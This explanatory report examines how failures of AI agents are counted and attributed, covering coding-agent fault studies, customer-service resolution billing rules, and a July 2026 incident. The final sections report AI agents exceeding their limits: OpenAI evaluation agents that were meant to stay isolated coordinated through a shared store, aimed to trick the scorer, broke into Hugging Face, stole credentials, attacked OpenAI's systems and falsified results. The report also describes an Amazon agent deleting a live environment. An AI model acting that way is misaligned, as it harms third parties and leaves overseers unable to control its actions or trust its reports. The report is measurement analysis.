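Some errors are fixed before anyone could count them. In a codebase written entirely by AI, *Between the Commits* (2026) found that 15 of 105 pieces of generated code contained errors that the AI corrected before committing the code (saving it to the project's history). Eight were mistakes in the tests, four were mistakes in the code itself, and three were failures to update a test after a correct change. These errors harmed no users, but they suggest that the reliability of a passed test depends on the agent that wrote it.

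### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) per engineer. By the end of the period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

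Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Each revert counts in the month when a developer makes it, whether the original change is a day or a year old. Because the figure doesn't match reverts with the changes they undid, it has no follow-up period and doesn't measure the share of changes that developers later reverted.

The difference matters when output is growing. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled in about a year, or around 9% growth a month. Suppose developers always revert 2% of changes, three months after merging them. Once output grows at that pace, reverts fall to about 1.5% of the pull requests in the month they appear, though the code is no better than before. He et al. acknowledge this dilution. It would be smaller if most reverts came within days.

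After the target was set, AI-authored pull requests were also 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. That is, reverts seldom carried the AI label, perhaps because undoing a change takes one command and doesn't require AI. The figure doesn't measure how often developers reverted AI code.

The study's one measure of what happens after a change is merged is whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within 7 or 14 days. Authors did so within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes, but they also opened more pull requests for new features. After adjusting for this activity, the difference was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The measure is coarse because it includes unrelated bug fixes, and authors opened a bug fix within a week about 45% of the time anyway. It also misses fixes by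 anyone else and faults that take more than two weeks to surface, such as the wrong refunds.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so a merge was probably weaker evidence of quality at the end of the study than at the start.

### Fixes and surviving lines

Three studies of open-source projects have followed individual changes for longer, comparing agents with people working on the same projects. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for a verified fix within 30 days, meaning a later pull request that corrected the specific change. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines added to 182 projects until someone changed or deleted them. Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It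 Survive?*, did the same for 2,802 pull requests.

| Study | Event | Follow-up | Agent code relative to human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix | 30 days | Odds ratio 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |
| Xia and Miller | Line changed or deleted | Up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.11 (0.85–1.45) |
| Xia and Miller | Line changed or deleted by a bug fix | Up to 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.51 (1.06–2.16) |
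| *Will It Survive?* | Line changed or deleted | 5 to 12 months | Hazard ratio 0.83 |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because whether a line survives is not a reliable sign of whether it is sound. Developers replace code for many reasons, including to add features, and faulty lines can stay in place. In Xia and Miller's data, agent and human lines disappeared at similar rates overall, but after 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agent lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

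The length of follow-up can also change the result. In *Will It Survive?*, agent lines changed at 1.01 times the human rate in the first 14 days and were changed less often only later, so a two-week study would have found no difference. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Popescu and colleagues that stopped after three weeks and found that human lines lasted longer.

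Rahman and colleagues then analysed the lines from the earlier study in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones. Only 3 of the 22 found this after accounting for how often a single edit changes many lines of the same project.

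Agents also differ from one another. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, and OpenHands' commits 34% more often. It also found that when a human fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict.

Counting only fixes by humans favours agents, because agents often repair their own work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes to agent changes and humans made 27.4%, while humans made 89.1% of the fixes to human changes. If agent changes needed fixing 1.6 times as often as human changes, counting only human fixes would make them appear to need fixing about half as often (1.6 × 0.274/0.891 ≈ 0.5).

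Other kinds of harm may never lead to a fix. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) linked AI-generated code at Google to a 5–8% increase in computing resource use. A program that wastes computing power still works, so there may be no incident or revert.

Security flaws can also go unnoticed for a long time. Xia and Miller ran a scanner on each change and found 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line in agent code as in human code. Yet agent code did not have a clearly higher rate of later security fixes, at 1.20 times the human rate (0.82 to 1.75). Either many of the warnings were harmless or nobody has fixed the flaws yet.

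Agents did better than humans on at least one check made at the time of the change. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can stop software that depends on the code from working, in 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human ones. The comparison didn't track these changes afterward, so it doesn't show how many of them broke anything.

### Recent changes have had less time to fail

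An observation is right-censored if it ends before the event has happened. If a change is three months old and nobody has found a fault in it, we know it lasted three months, but not whether it will last a year. When agent use is growing fast, agent changes are younger on average than human ones, so a simple count of faults per change makes agents look safer.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone finds the first fault in a given change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. People wrote most of the changes merged a year ago, and agents wrote most of those merged three months ago.

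| Age of the changes | Human: faulty / total | Agent: faulty / total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 102 / 900 (11.4%) | 11 / 100 (11.4%) |
| 3 months | 9 / 300 (3.0%) | 27 / 900 (3.0%) |
| All changes | 111 / 1,200 (9.3%) | 38 / 1,000 (3.8%) |

Agents and people have the same fault record among changes of similar age. In the totals, agents appear about 60% safer only because their changes are newer.

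Giving every change the same follow-up period removes the error. Counting only faults from the first three months gives both groups a rate of 3.0%, but discards 84 of the 149 known faults. Dividing the number of faults by the time in which a first fault could appear keeps them all. That time was about 11,100 months for the human changes and about 3,800 for the agent changes, so both rates are 1 fault per 100 months.

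Dividing by time works here only because the risk is constant. Real faults are often found early. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. Suppose the risk is 1% a month for three months and 0.2% a month afterwards. Changes followed for a year then average about 0.4% a month, while changes followed for three months average 1%, so the newer code appears 2.5 times as risky. As in the drug studies, a Cox model avoids both errors.

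Xia and Miller's raw figures show how a simple count might mislead. At the end of their study, 75.8% of agent lines remained, compared with 65.6% of human lines, yet the hazard ratio of 1.11 gives agents no advantage. Agent lines were younger on average, but that may not be the main reason for the discrepancy. The hazard ratio also compares lines within the same project and adjusts for file type. When the researchers looked only at the months from August 2025, when both groups were well represented, the gap between the survival curves was about the same.

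Trends over time are especially vulnerable to unequal follow-up. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) divides each project's use of agents into four successive periods and compares changes by whether they were later found to have introduced a bug. Bugs in changes from the last period have had the least time to surface. Unless each change is followed for the same length of time, the share found to be faulty could fall from one period to the next even if the agents never improved.

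Equal follow-up excludes the most recent changes, though. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required a full 30 days after each merge, which left 4,505 of their 6,774 agent changes and only 63 of 130 from Claude Code, whose changes were mostly recent. The newest agents always have the shortest record, so the fairest comparisons tend to cover older ones. All the agent changes in this study date from July 2025 or earlier, so we can't use them to estimate how often the agents of late 2026 make mistakes.

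### Who wrote the faulty line?

Researchers usually identify changes made by agents from signs such as an account name or a signature in the commit message. Rahman and Shihab checked 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, the work was mixed in 21.8%, and a person had made the substantive changes in 6.2%. The rest were unclear.

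The human group also includes some AI work. Rahman and colleagues estimate that AI had visibly written the code or the description in 5.5% of its pull requests. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers mix AI code with their own and don't always disclose it. OpenAI's Codex doesn't sign its commits, so they appear under the developer's name.

If these labelling errors are random, they change the measured ratio only slightly. With 6.2% of the agent group actually written by humans and 5.5% of the human group actually written by agents, a true ratio of 2 would be measured as about 1.84.

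Edits that developers make before merging are a bigger problem, because people are more likely to edit code that looks wrong. If a developer repairs an agent's mistake, the agent gets credit for a sound change, just as a safety driver's interventions improve a test car's record.

Edits after the merge can also cause a fault to be attributed to the wrong author. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, can show which commit last changed each line. If an agent writes a faulty line and a developer renames a variable in it a month later, Git will show the developer's commit for that line, not the agent's.

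Google records whether AI or a person produced each changed byte as the code is written, so Tran and colleagues didn't have to guess afterwards. But their AI category combines autocomplete with agents, so their data can't be used to assess agents alone. Even a perfect record of authorship wouldn't show whose code caused a fault. For example, an agent's function might work correctly until a developer calls it with the wrong units.

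### Tracing a failure to a step

Tools are fairly reliable at finding the commit that introduced a piece of code. Rahman and colleagues cite tests in which git's line-by-line search was right in 75% to 91% of cases, and a method that tracks smaller pieces of code was right in 94.5% to 99.2%.

Finding the step at which an agent went wrong is much harder than finding which agent was responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested automated methods for both on failure records from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

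An accuracy of 53.5% would be little better than guessing in a team of two agents, but much better in a team of ten. The 14.2% may also beat guessing when a record has dozens of steps, but an engineer who relied on it would look at the wrong step about six times out of seven. Neither accuracy is high enough to assign failures to agents automatically.

Newer tools produce more detailed diagnoses. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents one that examines each stage of an agent's work, from its plan to its final answer, and names a primary cause, any secondary causes and a level of confidence. The confidence depends partly on how well different checks agree, but the checks can share a mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The tool also compares what happened with correct answers built into a simulated environment, but engineers investigating a real outage rarely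 have such answers.

One early error can also produce several later ones. Jarmak gives the example of a planning error that caused four visible defects, and uses a counterfactual test to separate causes from symptoms. To apply such a test, an engineer could change the suspected step, rerun the later steps and see whether the failure disappears. This is better evidence than a label from another model, but it takes several runs because an agent may behave differently each time.

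### The outage at Amazon Web Services

Even with a perfect trace, it may be unclear whose failure it was. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

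Both explanations can be true. The agent may have made a bad choice, and its permissions may have allowed that choice to do far too much damage. Jarmak makes a related point about another incident, in which the same failure could affect both a database and its backups. A warning in an agent's instructions doesn't reduce the possible damage, which depends on what the agent can do.

Under either account, an agent took the harmful action, so a count of such incidents would include the outage. A count of "AI errors" would include it only if someone decided that the AI was at fault, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has an interest in that decision.

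Amazon's comparison with other tools is also incomplete. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but to tell whether agents do such things more often, we would need to know how many changes agents and people each make to live systems and how many of those changes cause outages.

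## Customer-service agents: silence and transfer to a person

Customers often just leave after a customer-service agent answers them, whether the answer was right or wrong, whereas a faulty code change may eventually cause an incident that someone investigates. The companies that sell these agents still have to decide which conversations succeeded, because many charge by the resolved conversation.

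### What counts as a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "That helped", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. The definition doesn't include how many hours of silence must pass before a resolution is assumed. A conversation that the customer leaves in frustration also counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Silence after Fin asks a clarifying question doesn't count, because Fin hasn't yet given an answer.

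If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. The rule doesn't mention customers who open a new conversation about the same problem.

Zendesk waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up. Under rules that took effect on 18 May 2026, if the customer does not, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent dealt with the request. If the model decides that it did, Zendesk counts the conversation as a "verified resolution" and charges for it. If not, the conversation is a "contained resolution", which is free. A resolution can therefore be "verified" by the language model alone, without the customer confirming anything.

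According to Zendesk's *What are the conversation statuses for AI agents Advanced*, a messaging session with an advanced agent ends after two hours by default, and the conversation then gets its final status. A customer who writes again after that starts a new session. Zendesk warns in *How does session timeout affect metadata and content in an AI agent* that the agent then loses the earlier context, so it may not recognise a repeated question.

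HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (updated in August 2026) also sets a 72-hour limit, counted from the visitor's last message. For a conversation to count as resolved, the agent must have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password. A hand-over prevents a resolution only if the visitor asks for it or triggers it with a phrase or guideline the business has set up. A visitor who replies "that didn't work" and gives up can therefore still count as resolved if the reply triggers no hand-over. An earlier, stricter version of the rule excluded any conversation that went to a person within 72 hours.

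SparrowDesk, a smaller seller, waits 24 hours, even if the customer has said thank you. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a language model's approval, but gives no waiting time. Atlassian does not charge for resolutions yet.

| Seller | When silence counts as a resolution | Waiting time | If the customer returns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Fin gave an answer and the customer didn't ask for more help | None stated | Charge cancelled if it is the same conversation |
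| Zendesk | A language model judges the request resolved | 72 hours | Not stated |
| HubSpot | The agent shared a source or acted, and the visitor triggered no hand-over | 72 hours | Earlier resolution stands; an email reply can lead to a second one |
| SparrowDesk | Nobody wrote again | 24 hours | Not stated |
| Atlassian | The answer was complete and a language model approves | None stated | Not stated |

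These differences make published rates hard to compare. Intercom reports that Fin's average resolution rate is 67%, but that figure is much stronger evidence if most of the resolutions were confirmed than if most were assumed. Businesses that use Fin can check this for their own conversations, because Intercom's reports list the two rates separately. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, a marketing page from another seller, acknowledges that most platforms define success in their own way and that "handled by AI" can include cases that the AI attempted and then passed to a person.

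### How the time limit changes the rate

The waiting time is the attribution window for deciding whether the agent succeeded. With a 72-hour limit, a customer's return counts against the agent only if it comes within 72 hours of the agent's last answer. If the window is too short, failures that bring customers back later are counted as successes.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the customer asks for a person, and the other 700 end in silence. Of those 700 customers, 100 return with the same problem within a day, and 80 more return by the end of the week. The 72-hour row of the table is calculated as if the 80 later returns were spread evenly over the remaining six days.

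| Time limit | Conversations counted as resolved | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 70% |
| 24 hours | 600 | 60% |
| 72 hours | About 573 | 57% |
| 7 days | 520 | 52% |

At $0.99 each, the bill would be $594 with the 24-hour limit and about $515 with the seven-day one. With the 24-hour limit, the business would pay about $79 more, for 80 answers that didn't solve the problem.

The resolution rate also depends on how the seller recognises a return. Suppose half of the 180 returning customers open a new conversation. A rule that checks only the original conversation misses all 90 of them, however long its time limit, so the resolution rate is 61%, slightly higher than with a 24-hour limit that recognises every returning customer. If the 90 new conversations also end in silence, they count as further resolutions, and the rate rises to 700 out of 1,090, or 64%. This could easily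 happen, since Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* treats one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions.

Even the 52% may be too high. If 100 of the 520 customers who never returned had given up or found help elsewhere, the agent would have solved only 42% of the problems. No time limit can correct for this, because these customers never come back.

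Some answers also delay the customer's return. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent reads that a status updates within 96 hours, but tells the customer that a bonus will arrive within 96 hours. A customer who believes this has no reason to complain for four days, and by then a 72-hour window has closed. A language model that judges only the text of the conversation could easily approve the answer.

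### Conversations that a person finishes

A resolution rate usually keeps transferred conversations in the denominator, so a transfer lowers it. The bigger problem arises when a company compares errors or satisfaction between conversations the agent finished and those a person finished, because the agent's group excludes every conversation that a person had to take over.

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) compares a chatbot to a gatekeeper, which handles some requests and transfers the rest to a person because they are hard to categorise or beyond its authority. The person therefore gets the hard cases rather than a random sample, along with any mistake the agent has already made.

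Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers have easy problems and 200 have hard ones. An agent or a person who handles a problem from the start fails on 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The agent starts every conversation and passes 150 of the hard problems to people, but its early mistakes raise the failure rate for those 150 from 40% to 50%.

| Conversations | Failures / total | Failure rate |
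|---|---|---|
| Finished by the agent | 60 / 850 | 7.1% |
| Finished by a person | 75 / 150 | 50.0% |
| All those the agent started | 135 / 1,000 | 13.5% |
| The same 1,000, if people had handled them from the start | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |

The agent appears to fail about a seventh as often as people do, yet using it causes 15 extra failures. The third row shows this harm because it counts every conversation in the group where it began, as an intention-to-treat analysis does.

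This resembles the immortal time in the heart transplant data. Patients had to survive the wait to enter the transplant group, and a conversation has to end without a transfer to enter the agent's group. In both cases, those that go badly early are counted in the other group.

The analogy with immortal time bias doesn't account for difficulty. Immortal time biases a comparison even if all the patients are equally ill, but conversations are transferred to a person because they are hard. Even if the company split each conversation at the moment of transfer, the person would still have the harder problems and the less patient customers.

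Transferred conversations contain immortal time in the strict sense, since the customer can't have given up before the transfer, but counting that time as the person's makes the agent look worse. Suppose customers give up once every 100 minutes, whoever is answering, and the agent handles 10,000 minutes of conversation while people handle 5,000. Customers then abandon 100 conversations with the agent and 50 with people. If 4,000 of the agent's minutes came before a transfer and the company counts them as the person's, the rates become 100 in 6,000 minutes for the agent and 50 in 9,000 for people. Customers now appear to give up on the agent at three times the rate they give up on people. The same way of keeping records can also make the agent's error rate look too low.

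*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gives companies an incentive to transfer hard cases or frustrated customers and leave the easier ones to the AI, since doing so can usually raise satisfaction. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues work at Nubank, a financial company that scores customer satisfaction separately for its AI agents and its human experts.

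The satisfaction score of Nubank's card-delivery agent rose by 37 points while the share of customers served without a person rose by 29 points, so more transfers can't explain the improvement. The agent scored 10 points below the human experts, but this comparison is less reliable because the experts also take over conversations that the AI can't finish, and their customers may be harder to please.

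Billing rules can also obscure transfers. If a business sets up a procedure that ends in a transfer, Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes the procedure but doesn't count it towards the resolution rate. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying when the business has told Fin to collect information before the transfer, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Intercom also ignores whether an employee replies after Fin has answered when it counts resolutions, unless the customer asks for more help. Intercom said the opposite at an event in May 2025 and later corrected itself in a forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). The customer who started the thread was "pretty shocked" by the correction.

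A fall in transfer messages may not mean that human staff have less work. In a test with 2,674 users, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) found that a new assistant routed users to a person in 3.08% of its replies, down from 5.60%. The rate at which staff actually took over fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

### Repeat contact in two experiments

To test a seller's resolution rate, researchers would need to check whether customers whose conversations were counted as resolved came back, through any channel, with the same problem. Two companies have measured repeat contact in randomised experiments, but neither experiment tested a seller's definition of resolution, so they are not enough to judge the published rates.

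Stoianov and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about a referral programme at their company, T-Tech. For eight days, they randomly assigned customers to the agent or to an older bot that followed fixed procedures, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent raised the share of conversations closed without a person from 63.3% to 80.8%. The researchers tracked repeat contact separately because, they note, a conversation can close without resolving the customer's problem.

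| Repeat contact within | Older bot | AI agent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 |
| 5 days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 |

The agent did better at every limit, but its lead shrank after the second day. Between 48 hours and five days, another 10.9% of contacts in the agent's group led to a return, compared with 8.6% in the bot's group. A study that stopped at 48 hours would have overstated the lasting benefit.

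The 80.8% is also less impressive when compared with the 39.8%. If both are shares of the same conversations, between 41% and 60% of all conversations ended without a person and without another contact in the next five days. The range is wide because we don't know how many of the returning customers had already spoken to a person. Some may also have returned about a different issue, which would make the agent's real success rate higher.

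Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions and 25.9% of the bot's. Critical errors were rare in the experiment, at 0.7%. After the launch, reviewers found errors in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations. The agent was clearly more accurate than the bot it replaced, but the experiment didn't compare it with people handling the same questions from the start.

Alibaba's experiment did make that comparison. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer-service workers on the company's Taobao shopping platform in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent on standardised problems, while the others handled all their chats themselves. A chat led to a repeat contact if the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of all chats in the study.

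Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points across all chats suitable for the agent, including those that a person took over. The increase was not statistically significant in the researchers' daily analysis, but a similar increase of 2.5 points was significant in their hourly analysis. They also matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled throughout, and compared the results by how the agent's chat had gone.

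| What happened in the agent's chat | Chats | Change in repeat contact (percentage points) | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | −0.6 | −0.86 |
| The system detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| A worker chose to take over | 1,362 | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| The system detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +6.0 | −0.93 |

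Only the 6.0-point increase in repeat contact is significant at the 5% level. If Alibaba had recorded each chat under whoever finished it, that increase would have appeared on the workers' record, not the agent's.

The 6.0 points can't all be attributed to the agent, however. The researchers matched chats on information available at the start, such as the type of problem and the tone of the first message, but some customers would have become frustrated with anyone. Workers also sent fewer messages after taking over these chats from the agent than they did in other transferred chats, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the workers had given up on fixing the problem.

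Selection instead favors the agent in the chats it finished alone, because these had gone smoothly enough to need no transfer, while the matched human chats included some that went badly. We would therefore expect clearly fewer repeat contacts after the agent's chats even if it was no better than a person, but the difference was only 0.6 points. Customers also rated these chats 0.86 points lower, so many who didn't come back may still have been unhappy.

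## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident: harm that no single run contains

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents passed work to one another during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents that made this possible had stopped running before the attack ended.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used a shared software store as a message board, and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About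 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They aimed to trick the automatic scorer using data on Hugging Face that might show how it worked. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

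| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others in the software store |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gain administrator access to the store |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | The store fails, and OpenAI replaces it |
| 8 July | Agents in new runs set up message boards again |
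| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems, and an alert leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

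### One incident or seven hundred

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues public reports of harm from AI, has a single entry for the July 2026 events, dated 11 July. The reporters Satter and Seetharaman describe the theft of OpenAI credentials and the tampering with its cloud environment as a "separate incident". Counting each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face as an incident gives about 700.

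Even counting by run is ambiguous. Wijk and colleagues use "run" for one agent's attempt at a task, while OpenAI also uses "evaluation run" for a whole group of agents. Neither the number of groups nor the exact number of agents is public. Suppose there were 20,000 agents in 20 groups, five of the groups contained attackers, and ExploitGym was one of ten evaluations under way in the same research environment.

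| Unit | Units with an attack / all units | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 700 / 20,000 | 3.5% |
| Group of agents launched together | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Evaluation | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Deployment (the whole research environment) | 1 / 1 | 100% |

Only the 700 and the single evaluation come from the investigation. In the example, the same event gives a rate of 3.5% or 100%, depending on the unit. A larger unit doesn't always give a higher rate, since that depends on how the attackers were spread across the groups.

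The 3.5% figure is much less certain than 20,000 observations would suggest, because the 700 cases are statistically closer to one outbreak than to separate failures. If the agents had acted independently, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3.2% to 3.8%. But they joined because other agents had made progress. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Without that discovery, the count might have been close to zero.

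Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. This rate is a better guide than the 3.5% figure to what happens when agents like these find such a board, because the 3.5% also depends on how many agents found the board.

Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, we also can't tell how much the model affected an agent's likelihood of taking part in the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents with each model, those using the research model were 19 times as likely to take part. If it launched ten times as many agents with the research model, they were only 1.9 times as likely.

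Comparing incidents counted in different units is worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. A table that listed those 19 events beside the database's one entry for Hugging Face would make the British test look 19 times as bad. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what counted as one incident and how much the agents were used.

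### What remained after the agents stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had exited by early that day. The copying of Hugging Face's source code began almost a day later, at 00:50 on 13 July. If the attribution window closed at the end of each run, that theft would not be attributed to the coordinators, even if other agents were using credentials and instructions the coordinators had left.

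Agents also passed work to one another before the attack. The agent that set up the main board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had received assignments that could be traced to the newer agent. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

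The events of 19 July show carry-over across a longer gap. OpenAI found that agents in a separate evaluation, running a different internal model, recovered material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. Agents had stolen the key to that access six days earlier, on 13 July. On 19 July, agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials, and took control of part of the test environment. Counting only what happened during the final runs would attribute all of this to the agents active that day and leave out the earlier agents' part in causing it.

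When two models share a memory, the one that causes more failures can look more reliable. Suppose models A and B each do 1,000 runs and each fails 10 times through its own mistakes. A also leaves false notes in the shared memory, which cause another 30 of B's runs to fail. Counting failed runs gives 10 for A and 40 for B, even though A caused 40 of the 50 failures.

| Rule | A's failures | B's failures | Rate ratio, A / B |
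|---|---|---|---|
| Count the run that failed | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Count the run that caused the failure | 40 | 10 | 4.00 |

Under the first rule, A looks four times as reliable as B. Replacing B with another copy of A still might not fix the problem, because the new copy would read the same notes. A longer time limit would help only if it let an investigator look at other agents' earlier runs as well as the failed agent's own.

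Clearing the shared files removes one source of carry-over but may leave others. The replacement store that OpenAI brought online on 6 July started empty, and agents had a new board within about two and a half days. OpenAI notes that the research model had been trained while an earlier board was in use, so the habit may have persisted in the model itself. Or the agents may have worked it out again, as an earlier agent had done in May without a board to learn from.

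OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the first messages in May or the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. In a LessWrong discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter objected that the activity had started before this period and continued after it. The 1,200 and the 700 therefore cover only part of a longer series of events, and we don't know how many agents the whole series involved.

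Investigators also need surviving records to find causes across runs. When an agent's working environment was reset, its recent activity disappeared from its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results that the agents had falsified, although the examples the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests.

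That was enough to reconstruct the main events, but only because OpenAI had kept the board as well as the transcripts. Another LessWrong commenter worried that coordination "won't be obvious from any individual transcript". If one agent posts a password and another uses it a day later, each transcript contains only part of the evidence.

### Defining an incident by its cause

Laws and international definitions of AI incidents mostly don't set time windows. They define an incident by whether an AI system led to a particular kind of harm, however long that took.

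| Definition | Causal wording | Status | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Published in 2024, not binding | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | Law, with duties that start at different dates | For high-risk systems, usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
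| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Varies by type, including "resulting from" and "causing" | In effect since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines AI incidents to include harm to health, property, communities and the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of rights. The definition covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", so everything from May to 19 July could count as one incident. But the OECD doesn't specify when a series ends and a new incident begins, so the same events could also count as several.

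The EU's list is narrower, covering only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk AI systems, the reporting deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules they depend on, in some cases until August 2028. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

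The Act may not cover the July incident. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but OpenAI was running it in a test with reduced safeguards.

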